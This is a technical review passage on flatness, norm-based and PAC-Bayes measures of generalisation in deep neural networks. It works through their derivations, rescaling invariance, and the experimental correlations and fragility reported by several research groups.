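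Neyshabur and colleagues accept that none of the measures they examined explains all the observations. They see "no clear choice yet", although they think some combination of expected sharpness and norms captures much of the behaviour. They also do not explain how the choice of optimisation algorithm leads training to networks with low values of these measures.

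## The case for perturbation measured relative to weight size

After their experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues favoured some combination of expected sharpness and a norm. The reason to combine them is that a perturbation is large or small only relative to the weight it changes. Adding 0.1 changes a weight of 10 by 1% but doubles a weight of 0.1. Researchers who take this view therefore scale either the perturbation or the curvature to the size of the weights. The theoretical starting point is a PAC-Bayes bound.

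### The PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply to a network with random weights. Let Q be the normal distribution centred on the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ on every weight, so that drawing a network from Q means adding noise to the trained one. Let P be a second distribution, the prior, which must not depend on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

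The proof starts with a single network that does not depend on the data. Let Δ be its expected loss minus its training loss on n examples, and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that Δ exceeds t in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²). It follows by integration that the average of e^(nΔ²) over possible training sets is at most 3. The same limit holds for a random network from P, because P does not depend on the data either. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − q over the draw of the training set,

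average under P of e^(nΔ²) ≤ 3/q

The trained network does depend on the data, so the argument has to move from P to Q. For any function φ of the weights,

average under Q of φ ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average under P of e^φ)

Now set φ = nΔ². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

average under Q of Δ ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(3/q)) / n)

It remains to work out the divergence. Let P be normal noise around zero with the same standard deviation σ. At the point w + δ, the logarithm of the ratio of densities is (‖w + δ‖² − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²), which equals (‖w‖² + 2w·δ)/(2σ²). The term w·δ averages to zero, so the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). The bound becomes

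average expected loss at w + δ ≤ L(w) + expected sharpness + √((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(3/q)) / n)

For a network with a squared norm of 1,000, trained on 50,000 examples, noise of 0.1 gives a divergence of 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 and, ignoring the logarithm, a last term of 1. The bound is then useless, because the loss cannot exceed 1. Noise of 0.5 reduces the divergence to 2,000 and the last term to 0.2, but it raises the training loss more. If the Hessian has a trace of 1, the approximation ½σ² × trace gives a rise of 0.005 at the lower noise level and 0.125 at the higher one, so the higher level gives a much lower total. If the trace is 10, the rise at the higher level is 1.25, and the bound is useless again.

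One can also look for the best noise level. In the same approximation, the sum of the two terms is smallest when σ³ = ‖w‖/(trace(H) × √(2n)), and its value there is

1.5 × (‖w‖² × trace(H) / (2n))^(1/3)

The norm and the curvature appear only together in this expression, so a flat enough loss can offset large weights, and small enough weights can offset a sharp loss. For the example with a trace of 1, the best noise level is about 0.46 and the sum is about 0.32.

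The bound applies to the average over noisy copies of the network, not to the trained network. Kwon and colleagues extend it to the trained network by assuming that noise does not lower the expected loss. One also has to choose σ in advance, or from a list fixed in advance, which adds only the logarithm of the list's length. Centring the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero replaces ‖w‖² with the squared distance between the initial and trained weights.

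The bound remains true after the weights of a ReLU network are rescaled, but it is looser for badly balanced weights because both the norm and the curvature grow. It is less satisfactory for ranking networks, since two copies of the same function can receive very different values. The measures in the rest of this section are meant to remove that difference.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues define adaptive sharpness as

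max over ‖T⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

where T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight. Multiplying by T⁻¹ expresses each perturbation as a fraction of its weight. With p = ∞, every weight may change by up to the fraction ρ. With p = 2, the squares of the fractions must add up to at most ρ².

In the network with two weights a and b and output abx, write the perturbed weights as a(1 + u) and b(1 + v). Since ab = 1, the output at x = 1 is (1 + u)(1 + v) and the loss is

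½((1 + u)(1 + v) − 1)²

The weights no longer appear in the expression, so adaptive sharpness is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With p = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst choice is u = v = 0.0707, which gives an adaptive sharpness of 0.0107. Ordinary worst-case sharpness at radius 0.1 is also 0.0107 at (1, 1), but about 0.50 at (10, 0.1).

The general proof uses the same substitution. Suppose a rescaling A leaves the loss unchanged. Then each perturbation δ of the original weights has the same effect on the loss as the perturbation Aδ of the rescaled weights. The entries of T grow or shrink by the same factors as the weights, so Aδ is the same size relative to the rescaled weights as δ is relative to the original ones. Both maximisations therefore cover the same set of networks. The argument holds for rescaling single units as well as whole layers. It fails for single units if one normalises each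 layer by its spectral or Frobenius norm, because one number per layer cannot compensate for changes to individual units.

In practice the invariance is only approximate, because Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to every entry of T so that weights of zero can move. They also offer a version for convolutional networks that scales perturbations by the length of each filter instead of the size of each weight. Biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, need separate treatment because a network's outputs can stay the same when its biases shift. Giving biases a fixed unit of perturbation solves this.

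The theory linking adaptive sharpness to generalisation is weaker than the proof of its invariance. In the PAC-Bayes bound, giving weight i its own noise level σᵢ in both the prior and the posterior changes the divergence to the sum of wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²). If σᵢ is ρ|wᵢ|, each term is 1/(2ρ²), so for a given ρ the total depends only on the number of weights. For a million weights, 50,000 examples and ρ = 0.1, the penalty is about 32, although the loss cannot exceed 1. This prior would also depend on the trained weights, so the proof would not apply.

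Kwon and colleagues prove a different bound, in which the penalty is an increasing function of ‖w‖²/(η²ρ²). This is the penalty for ordinary sharpness at radius ηρ. The bound is valid because a ball of that radius always fits inside the stretched region, so the worst loss in the region is at least as high as the worst loss in the ball. But the bound gives no reason to expect adaptive sharpness to predict better than ordinary sharpness, and its penalty still changes when the weights are rescaled.

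The case for adaptive sharpness therefore depends on experiments. Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay coefficients and rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They computed Kendall's tau between each measure and the generalisation gap, first over all the networks and then within groups of networks that differed in only one setting.

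| Setting that varies | Ordinary, p = 2 | Adaptive, p = 2 | Ordinary, p = ∞ | Adaptive, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay produces smaller weights, so a perturbation of fixed size raises the loss more, even if the network generalises better. Measuring the perturbation relative to the weights corrects for this. For batch size and learning rate, ordinary sharpness already ordered the networks fairly well, and the correction adds at most 0.04. Neither measure predicts the effect of dropout.

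### Curvature multiplied by squared weights

The best PAC-Bayes bound depends on the squared parameter norm times the Hessian trace, so that product is a candidate measure. However, the product is not invariant to rescaling when it is computed over a whole network. In the two-weight network it is (a² + b²)², which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 10,002 at (10, 0.1).

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* computes the product separately for each layer:

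layerwise measure = ‖W‖_F² × trace(H_W)

where H_W contains the second derivatives with respect to that layer's weights only. Rescaling a layer changes its squared norm and its curvature by opposite factors, so the product stays the same. A second version uses the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace.

The layerwise measure is protected against rescaling a whole layer but not a single unit. Suppose a layer has two units, each with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and a curvature trace of 1. The layerwise measure is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10, with a compensating change in the next layer, raises it to (100 + 1) × (0.01 + 1), or about 102, because the first unit's large squared norm now multiplies the second unit's curvature. Multiplying squared norm by curvature within each unit and then adding gives 2 before and after the rescaling.

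The paper that proposed the layerwise measure tested it on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with four ways of setting the initial weights and four batch sizes, with nine runs of each setup. In the last hidden layer, the trace version had a correlation of 0.91 with the difference between test and training loss, and the eigenvalue version had a lower correlation. When the layers of every network were then rescaled by random factors between 5 and 25, the layerwise measures did not change, but the correlation of the unscaled Hessian measures became very weak.

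The learning rate rose with the batch size in this experiment, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The measure's proposers accept that a low value in one layer cannot explain good performance by itself, and suggest taking the sum or the maximum over layers. They justify the measure by its invariance and its correlation, but give no theorem that connects it to the generalisation gap.

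Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, removed the effect of scale without multiplying by the weights. They define the measure as the lowest Hessian trace that any rescaling of the layers can produce. If factors α₁ to α_L multiply the L layers, and their product is 1, the trace for layer i becomes trace(Hᵢ)/αᵢ². A sum of L positive numbers is at least L times their geometric mean, and a suitable choice of factors makes the two equal. The minimum is therefore

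minimum sharpness = L × (trace(H₁) × … × trace(H_L))^(1/L)

In the two-weight network, the traces for the individual weights are b² and a², so the minimum sharpness is 2√(a²b²) = 2 in both settings. This is also the smallest value of the ordinary trace, which occurs at a = b = 1. The measure is again invariant only to rescaling whole layers.

Ibayashi and colleagues also found a quicker way to compute the trace exactly, which took 0.019 seconds instead of 11.05 for a fully connected network and 100 examples. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled, and defined the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy. Minimum sharpness correlated with the gap about as strongly as normalised sharpness, an earlier scale-invariant measure. This evidence comes only from the measure's proposers, and random labels are an easy test.

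### Relative flatness and locally constant labels

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed two years after the layerwise measure, has a more explicit connection to the generalisation gap. They divide a network at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of m features φ(x), which the chosen layer multiplies by its weight matrix W. For any m × m matrix A,

W(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (W + WA)φ(x)

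The left side perturbs the features in proportion to their size, and the right side perturbs the weights in proportion to theirs, with the same effect on the output. Perturbing the weights therefore also tests how the network would perform on examples similar to the training examples.

Petzka and colleagues surround each training example with a small cloud of perturbed feature vectors and write the generalisation gap as the sum of two parts. The first, representativeness, is the error made by treating the clouds as the true distribution of the data. The second, feature robustness, is the average loss in the clouds minus the loss at the training examples. If all the points in a cloud have the same correct label as the example at its centre, feature robustness equals the rise in training loss under a perturbation WA, by the identity above.

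Let A be a random rotation multiplied by a small number ρ. It replaces each unit's weight vector with a perturbation in a random direction, with ρ times the original length. Perturbations of different units keep the same angles to one another as the original vectors, which is why relative flatness includes inner products between units. At a minimum, the average rise in loss is approximately

ρ²/(2m) × relative flatness

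If the clouds represent the data well, this is also approximately the generalisation gap. The derivation requires the network to be at a local minimum, the features to determine the correct label without noise, and the labels to stay approximately constant near the training examples. The last condition is plausible for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but much less plausible for regression, where the correct answer varies smoothly with the input.

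Petzka and colleagues tested this condition with artificial data, in which they could control the distance between two classes. At each distance they generated 100 datasets of 500 examples and measured the correlation between relative flatness and the gap. The correlation grew with the distance between the classes and disappeared when labels often changed between neighbouring points.

A full generalisation bound also has to limit the representativeness error. With a smooth density in feature space, the bound has the form

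gap ≲ n^(−2/(4+m)) × (relative flatness/(2m) + constants that depend on the data)

The dependence on m makes the bound shrink very slowly as the training set grows. With 84 features and 50,000 examples, the factor in front is 0.78, and doubling the number of examples lowers it only to 0.77. The constants may also differ between networks, because each network learns its own features, so a network with a lower relative flatness does not necessarily have a smaller bound.

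The test on real images used 110 minima of LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, reached with different learning rates, batch sizes, initial weights and optimisers. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the loss gap than did the Hessian trace, the parameter norm, a PAC-Bayes measure or the Fisher-Rao norm. Randomly rescaling the layers did not change relative flatness or the Fisher-Rao norm, but it greatly weakened the correlations for the other three measures. The Fisher-Rao norm had the weakest correlation of the five before rescaling, so invariance to rescaling alone does not make a measure a good predictor.

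### The Fisher-Rao norm

The Fisher-Rao norm considers a single direction, that of the weight vector itself. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define its square as

Fisher-Rao norm² = average over examples of (w · g)²

where g is the slope of the loss on one example with respect to the weights. The product w · g is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. If one takes the average over labels that follow the network's own predicted probabilities, the result equals the average curvature along the weight vector, wᵀHw.

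This curvature has a simple form in a ReLU network without biases. With L layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores f by c to the power L. The derivative at c = 1 is Lf, and the chain rule gives

Fisher-Rao norm² = L² × average of (f · ∂loss/∂f)²

The Fisher-Rao norm depends on the weights only through the scores, so any two networks with the same architecture and the same function have the same norm, even if rescaling cannot turn one into the other. The path norm can differ between such networks, because two paths can cancel in the output and still add to the norm. In the two-weight network, wᵀHw is 2a²b² + 2ab = 4 in both settings.

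Scaling all the weights by the same factor does not change which class the network chooses, so the Fisher-Rao norm measures only how strongly the loss depends on the overall size of the scores. For cross-entropy, ∂loss/∂f is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that assigns 1 to the correct class. As a network becomes certain of the correct answer on every training example, this difference approaches zero faster than the scores grow, so the Fisher-Rao norm computed with the true training labels also approaches zero.

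Liang and colleagues prove that the Fisher-Rao norm controls capacity in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. For n training examples with d values each, the Rademacher complexity is at most (Fisher-Rao norm/L) × √(d/n). With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, the square root is about 0.25, and it does not depend on the network's width or depth.

The proof does not extend to ReLU networks. Liang and colleagues show that the Fisher-Rao norm divided by L is never larger than the spectral or path norm multiplied by a suitable factor for the data. A capacity bound would need the opposite inequality, because a network with a small Fisher-Rao norm can still have a large spectral norm. The bound for ReLU networks therefore contains an extra term for how badly networks with a small spectral norm approximate the rest of the networks with a small Fisher-Rao norm,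 and the argument does not ensure that this term is small.

Liang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. With two hidden layers and true labels, the Fisher-Rao norm fell along with the generalisation gap as the width grew from 200 to 1,000 units. This improves on the ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ path measures, which rose with width in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment. Liang and colleagues' plots also show the norm following the gap as they gave random labels to more of the examples. The Fisher-Rao norm separated true from random labels slightly better than the spectral norm did. It was 1.59 times as high for random labels as for true ones (35.98 against 22.68), while the spectral norm was 1.50 times as high.

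### Takeuchi's criterion

In 1976, Kei Takeuchi derived a classical statistical result that gives the expected gap directly, with the curvature in the denominator. It applies to models that may not contain the true distribution. Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss, H the Hessian of the expected loss there, and C the average of ggᵀ, where g is again the slope of the loss on a single example. Let ḡ be the average slope over the n training examples at w*, which is not exactly zero because the training set is only a sample.

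Training moves the weights from w* to about w* − H⁻¹ḡ. This move lowers the training loss by ½ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ and raises the expected loss by the same amount. At w* itself, the training loss and the expected loss are equal on average. The gap after training is therefore ḡᵀH⁻¹ḡ on average, and since ḡ varies with covariance C/n,

expected gap ≈ trace(C × H⁻¹) / n

Strong curvature here keeps the trained weights close to w*, while variation between examples pushes them away. If the model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, C equals H, and the trace equals the number of weights regardless of curvature. This special case is Akaike's information criterion.

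Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, propose a measure that resembles Takeuchi's criterion. They replace H with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how fast the predicted probabilities change as the weights change. After sufficient training, F approximates the Hessian. Their information geometric sharpness is

average over training examples of gᵀF⁻¹g

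with a pseudo-inverse if F has directions of zero curvature. The unit of perturbation is now a change in the network's predictions. As a result, the measure is invariant to smooth nonlinear changes of coordinates as well as to rescaling. Jang and colleagues showed that such changes can alter relative flatness, the Fisher-Rao norm and the Hessian trace by large factors.

They also compared the measures on ordinary trained networks. They did not propose relative flatness or the Fisher-Rao norm, so this is an independent test of both. The numbers are each measure's correlation coefficient with test loss minus training loss.

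| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information geometric sharpness | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Hessian trace | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Relative flatness | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.366 | 0.233 |

Relative flatness has no clear advantage over the plain Hessian trace here. It is slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on MNIST, although it led in the LeNet5 experiment. One possible reason is that ordinary training rarely produces badly unbalanced weights, so a measure that depends on scale loses little. The Fisher-Rao norm is the worst predictor in both studies. The measure that Jang and colleagues proposed ranks first in the table, with a modest lead over the Hessian trace.

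### The soft rank of the Hessian

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that researchers have been measuring the right matrix in the wrong way. Their measure follows from Takeuchi's criterion when training includes weight decay. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If C equals H, the trace in Takeuchi's formula is

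soft rank = trace(H(H + λI)⁻¹) = the sum over eigenvalues h of h/(h + λ)

An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the weight decay, determine the weights. With λ = 0.01, the eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.001 give a soft rank of 2.08. Making one sharp direction much sharper hardly changes the soft rank. Raising the largest eigenvalue from 10 to 1,000 raises the trace from about 11 to 1,001 but leaves the soft rank at 2.08.

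This saturation also limits the effect of rescaling. For the two-weight network and λ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1). Both values approach 1 as λ approaches zero, because rescaling does not change the ordinary rank of the Hessian. Shoham and colleagues add that Dinh and colleagues' argument does not apply to training with weight decay, since rescaling changes the penalty.

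Their theorem requires a calibrated network, one whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, 80% of the images to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of "cat" must be cats. The network's errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Under these conditions, n times the expected gap approaches the soft rank as n grows, apart from a small error that depends on λ. This gap includes the weight decay penalty in both losses. The theorem describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit, but many networks in practice have more weights than training examples.

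Without calibration, the approximation gains another factor:

n × expected gap ≈ (trace(C) / trace(F)) × soft rank

The ratio compares the network's squared error with its uncertainty. An overfitted network makes confident mistakes on new data, so the true ratio is large, but the ratio on its training set is close to zero. Shoham and colleagues prove that if the network gives every correct training label a probability of at least 1 − ε, the training estimate of the ratio is at most 2ε. One can therefore estimate the soft rank from training data but not the factor that multiplies it, and the prediction becomes less reliable as overfitting increases.

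The experiments used two fully connected networks and one small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The training sets had 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and the training runs used three batch sizes, three learning rates and several weight decay coefficients. The Fisher matrix, computed from training data, replaced the Hessian.

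| Measure | Kendall's tau with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Soft rank, block approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The difference between 0.84 and 0.28 is large, and even the crude diagonal version does much better than the trace. But the design probably favours the soft rank. The networks differed in dataset and number of training examples, which can both greatly affect the gap, so a measure can score well by tracking task difficulty. Unlike the trace, the soft rank also contains λ, one of the settings that varied. All the evidence comes from small networks and from the researchers who proposed the soft rank.

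### An exact measure for convolutional networks

Relative flatness normally requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute or subject to random error if one estimates them. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* avoids both problems for a common kind of convolutional network, in which the last layer averages its outputs over all positions in the image and turns the averages into class probabilities. If pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and v is the average input to the last layer, the Hessian trace for one example is

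trace(H) = ‖v‖² × the sum over classes of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Weighting each class by the squared length of its weight vector kⱼ gives the new measure:

‖v‖² × the sum over classes of ‖kⱼ‖² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

averaged over the examples. In one benchmark with 100 inputs and 100 filters, this took 0.016 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for Hutchinson's method with 500 random vectors.

The formula omits the products between different classes that relative flatness contains, so adding the same vector to every kⱼ can change its value. That addition shifts all the scores equally and leaves both the probabilities and the full relative flatness unchanged. Rescaling a single unit that feeds the last layer can also change the formula's value, although the paper claims invariance for individual units. For example, the product ‖v‖² × ‖kⱼ‖² is 4 when v = (1, 1) and kⱼ = (1, 1), but about 102 when v = (0.1, 1) and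 kⱼ = (10, 1), even though the score is 2 in both cases.

The main experiment used 84 versions of ResNet-18 that started from weights trained on ImageNet and were trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. They differed in optimiser, learning rate, batch size and random seed. The measure's correlation with the generalisation gap (validation loss minus training loss) was 0.76 by Spearman's coefficient, another rank coefficient between −1 and 1, and 0.58 by ordinary linear correlation. Networks trained with AdamW had higher values of the measure and larger gaps than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between the two optimisers.

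The result did not carry over well to other architectures. The Spearman correlation was 0.443 for DenseNet-121 and 0.118 for VGG-16. A correlation of 0.118 is of little use for choosing between networks, although the paper describes these results as a consistent positive correlation.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, produced a more serious problem. The 20 runs within each of four augmentation methods gave Spearman correlations between 0.584 and 0.725, but the measure put the methods themselves in the wrong order. Networks trained without augmentation had the lowest average value, 2.51, and the largest average generalisation gap, 0.265. Random crops and flips raised the average value to 4.33 and reduced the gap to 0.179. Anyone using the measure to choose between these two methods would have picked the one with 73.5% test accuracy over the one with 82.1%.

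## The case against measures computed from trained weights

A third position holds that norms and sharpness, both computed from one particular set of trained weights, reflect the choice of parameters and the training recipe more than the function the network has learned. Zhang and Louis (2025) give the strongest version of this case in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. Small changes in training, such as a different learning rate (the size of each training step), often leave a network's test error almost unchanged, so a measure that captures what drives generalisation should barely change either. Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if such a training change greatly alters its value or reverses its trend.

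The fragility audit tracks each measure as the training set grows, as training continues after the network has fitted every example, and as the data become harder to learn.

### A path norm that depends on the optimiser

Zhang and Louis's main example is the path norm, which many researchers regard as the strongest norm-based measure. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum or Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

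| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few images | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls, then rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Test error fell gradually with more data in all three cases and differed little between them. Zhang (2025) reports that the rise in the second row begins at about 20,000 images, in *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis that contains a version of the same study. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not help. Under SGD, the ratio was about ten times lower but followed the same trend.

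The definition of the measure accounts for part of this behaviour, though the measure still fails to follow the test error. Zhang and Louis divide the path norm by √n, where n is the number of training examples, so going from 100 to 50,000 images lowers it by a factor of 22 even if the weights stay the same. Depth also turns modest differences in each layer into huge differences in the path norm. Ignoring skip connections, making the weights of every layer 32% larger multiplies the path norm of a 50-layer network by about a million.

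A simpler model shows how the trend itself can change. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the training procedure determines which one it reaches. Zhang studies the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, the p-th root of the sum of |w|ᵖ, for p between 1 and 2. Values of p near 1 favour a few large weights, and p = 2 favours many small ones. One can then measure the size of that solution with a different norm, ℓr, where r lies between 1 and p. For random normal inputs and enough data, Zhang proves that the ℓr norm levels off if r is greater than 2(p − 1). Otherwise it scales as

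n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1)))

The sum of absolute weights (r = 1) levels off if training favours p = 1.2, where the threshold is 0.4, but grows as n^0.375 if training favours p = 1.8, where the threshold is 1.6. Zhang and Louis suggest that SGD and Adam may similarly favour different solutions in ResNet-50, although the theorem does not cover deep networks.

### Drift after the network has fitted the training set

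Zhang and Louis next kept training ResNet-50 after it had classified every training image correctly. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, training accuracy reached 100% after about 27 epochs (passes through the training set). The path norm was near 500 and then slowly declined. With Adam at the same rate, accuracy reached 100% after about 114 epochs, while the path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising afterwards. With Adam at 0.001, the path norm dropped quickly at first and rose moderately later. Test error remained on a similar scale in all three runs.

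Zhang's thesis gives the same two epochs for the runs at 0.01, but reports that the path norm under Adam rises from about 1 to more than 100. The two accounts agree on the direction of the drift but differ a hundredfold in the size of the norm, so the trends are better evidence than the individual values.

The parameter norm and the distance of the weights from their initial values also drifted upwards under Adam, but stayed level under SGD. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the scores under cross-entropy loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio of path norm to margin rose as well. The inverse of the margin also settled near a floor under both optimisers, but it would have kept falling if the scores had grown steadily.

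Because of the drift, a comparison between two networks can depend on when each run ended. Zhang and Louis recommend comparing networks at the same milestone, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy.

### Noisy labels, shuffled pixels and different datasets

A good measure should also rise when the data become harder. Neyshabur and colleagues found that norms divided by the margin were higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones, but they did not test whether this depends on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 images and randomised a growing share of the labels. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose gradually with the amount of noise. At 0.001, it fell about a hundredfold as soon as they added any noise and then levelled off. With SGD, the path norm also rose with noise at the higher learning rate,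 0.1, and fell at the lower one, 0.001.

A more extreme test used MNIST digits with the pixels of each image shuffled independently at random. This destroys the information in the images, so a network can memorise the training set but can only guess on new images. The figures below are for ResNet-50 on a two-class task.

| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD | 0.022 | 2,980 |
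| Original | Adam | 0.016 | 0.173 |
| Shuffled | SGD | 0.460 | 117 |
| Shuffled | Adam | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the original images, changing the optimiser changed the path norm by a factor of about 17,000. Destroying the information in the images had a much smaller effect, and in the wrong direction. Under SGD, the nearly useless network trained on the destroyed images had a path norm about 25 times lower than the accurate network trained on the originals.

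A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings but failed in another way. It is

√((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/q) + 10) / n)

where σ is the amount of noise the trained weights tolerate before training error passes a set limit, and q is a fixed probability of failure. Previous comparisons had rated this measure among the best of its kind. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same training settings. The test errors were clearly different, but the measure had almost the same value for all three datasets at each training set size.

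The measure also fell at almost the same rate on each dataset, which the formula helps to explain. If the ratio ‖w‖/σ changes little, a hundredfold increase in n lowers the measure about tenfold, regardless of the images. This insensitivity to the dataset is a serious failing in an explanation of generalisation. It matters less when choosing between networks all trained on CIFAR-10, because the measure then does not have to reflect that MNIST is easier.

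The label-noise test is more worrying for that purpose. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the same PAC-Bayes measure stayed between about 12 and 13 at every noise level. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose only from 3.6 to 4.7. A network trained with SGD on clean labels therefore scored far worse than one trained with Adam on random labels.

### How normalisation layers let weights grow

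In a network with normalisation layers, some weights can change drastically without changing the function the network computes. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's values over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a unit produces the values 1 and 3 for two examples. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the raw values to 10 and 30, the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to 10, so the normalised values are still −1 and 1. No other weight has to change, whereas an ordinary ReLU unit would need its outgoing weights divided by 10.

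If normalisation follows every layer, the training loss satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for every positive number c. The loss is then constant along the direction of w, so its gradient g is perpendicular to w. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives, by Pythagoras' theorem,

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Without weight decay, every training step lengthens the weight vector, even if the function hardly improves. The parameter norm therefore depends partly on the number and size of the training steps.

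Sharpness falls when the weights are scaled up. A perturbation cδ of the weights cw has the same effect as a perturbation δ of the weights w, so the gradient at cw is smaller than the gradient at w by a factor of c, and the Hessian is smaller by a factor of c². Making all the weights ten times larger therefore lowers the Hessian trace a hundredfold, while every prediction and the adaptive sharpness stay the same.

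These facts also make it possible to train the same function with very different weights. Consider gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ)w_t − ηg(w_t)

Let k be slightly greater than 1, and define larger weights v_t = kᵗw_t, which compute the same function. The gradient at v_t is g(w_t)/kᵗ. Multiplying the update by k^(t+1) gives

v_{t+1} = k(1 − ηλ)v_t − k^(2t+1)ηg(v_t)

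This is still gradient descent, but with an exponentially growing learning rate and weaker weight decay. If k = 1/(1 − ηλ), the weight decay disappears. Li and Arora studied this case in 2019. Zhang and Louis prove a more general equivalence that includes momentum.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, that value of k is about 1.00005. After 100,000 steps, the weights are about 148 times as large as in the original run, and the learning rate has grown by a factor of about 22,000. The two networks still make identical predictions at every step.

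Zhang and Louis tried growing schedules of this kind on a fully connected network for MNIST, with normalisation after each hidden layer and a fixed output layer. As they increased the growth factor, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10%.

The result is puzzling for the PAC-Bayes measure described above, because weights that are c times larger should also tolerate c times as much noise, leaving ‖w‖/σ unchanged. The fixed output layer may explain the result, since its weights do not grow and so cannot tolerate more noise.

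Whether growing weights affect the path norm depends on how one handles the normalisation layers. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each unit. One can therefore merge it with the preceding layer by dividing that layer's weights by the standard deviation and multiplying them by a learned factor. Multiplying the original weights by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation by 10, so the merged weights stay the same. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) merges the layers this way before computing any measure, and Neyshabur and colleagues did much the same.

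Zhang and Louis refer to that 2020 paper for implementation details but do not mention batch normalisation when they define the path norm. In their MNIST experiment, a path norm computed from merged weights should have stayed constant as long as the function did. The path norm they reported rose, which suggests that they either did not merge the layers or used a type of normalisation that cannot be merged. If they also did not merge the layers of ResNet-50, some of the difference between SGD and Adam may come from weight scale that has no effect on the function. The experiments would then be strong evidence against computing a path norm from raw weights, but weaker evidence against the path norm itself.

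### The instability score

To compare many measures at once, Zhang and Louis defined an instability score. They take all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. If C and C′ are the values of a measure for the two networks in a pair,

instability score = median over pairs of |ln C − ln C′|

A score of 0.69 means the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with nearly equal test error. A second version of the score subtracts the variation between random seeds and gives a similar ordering.

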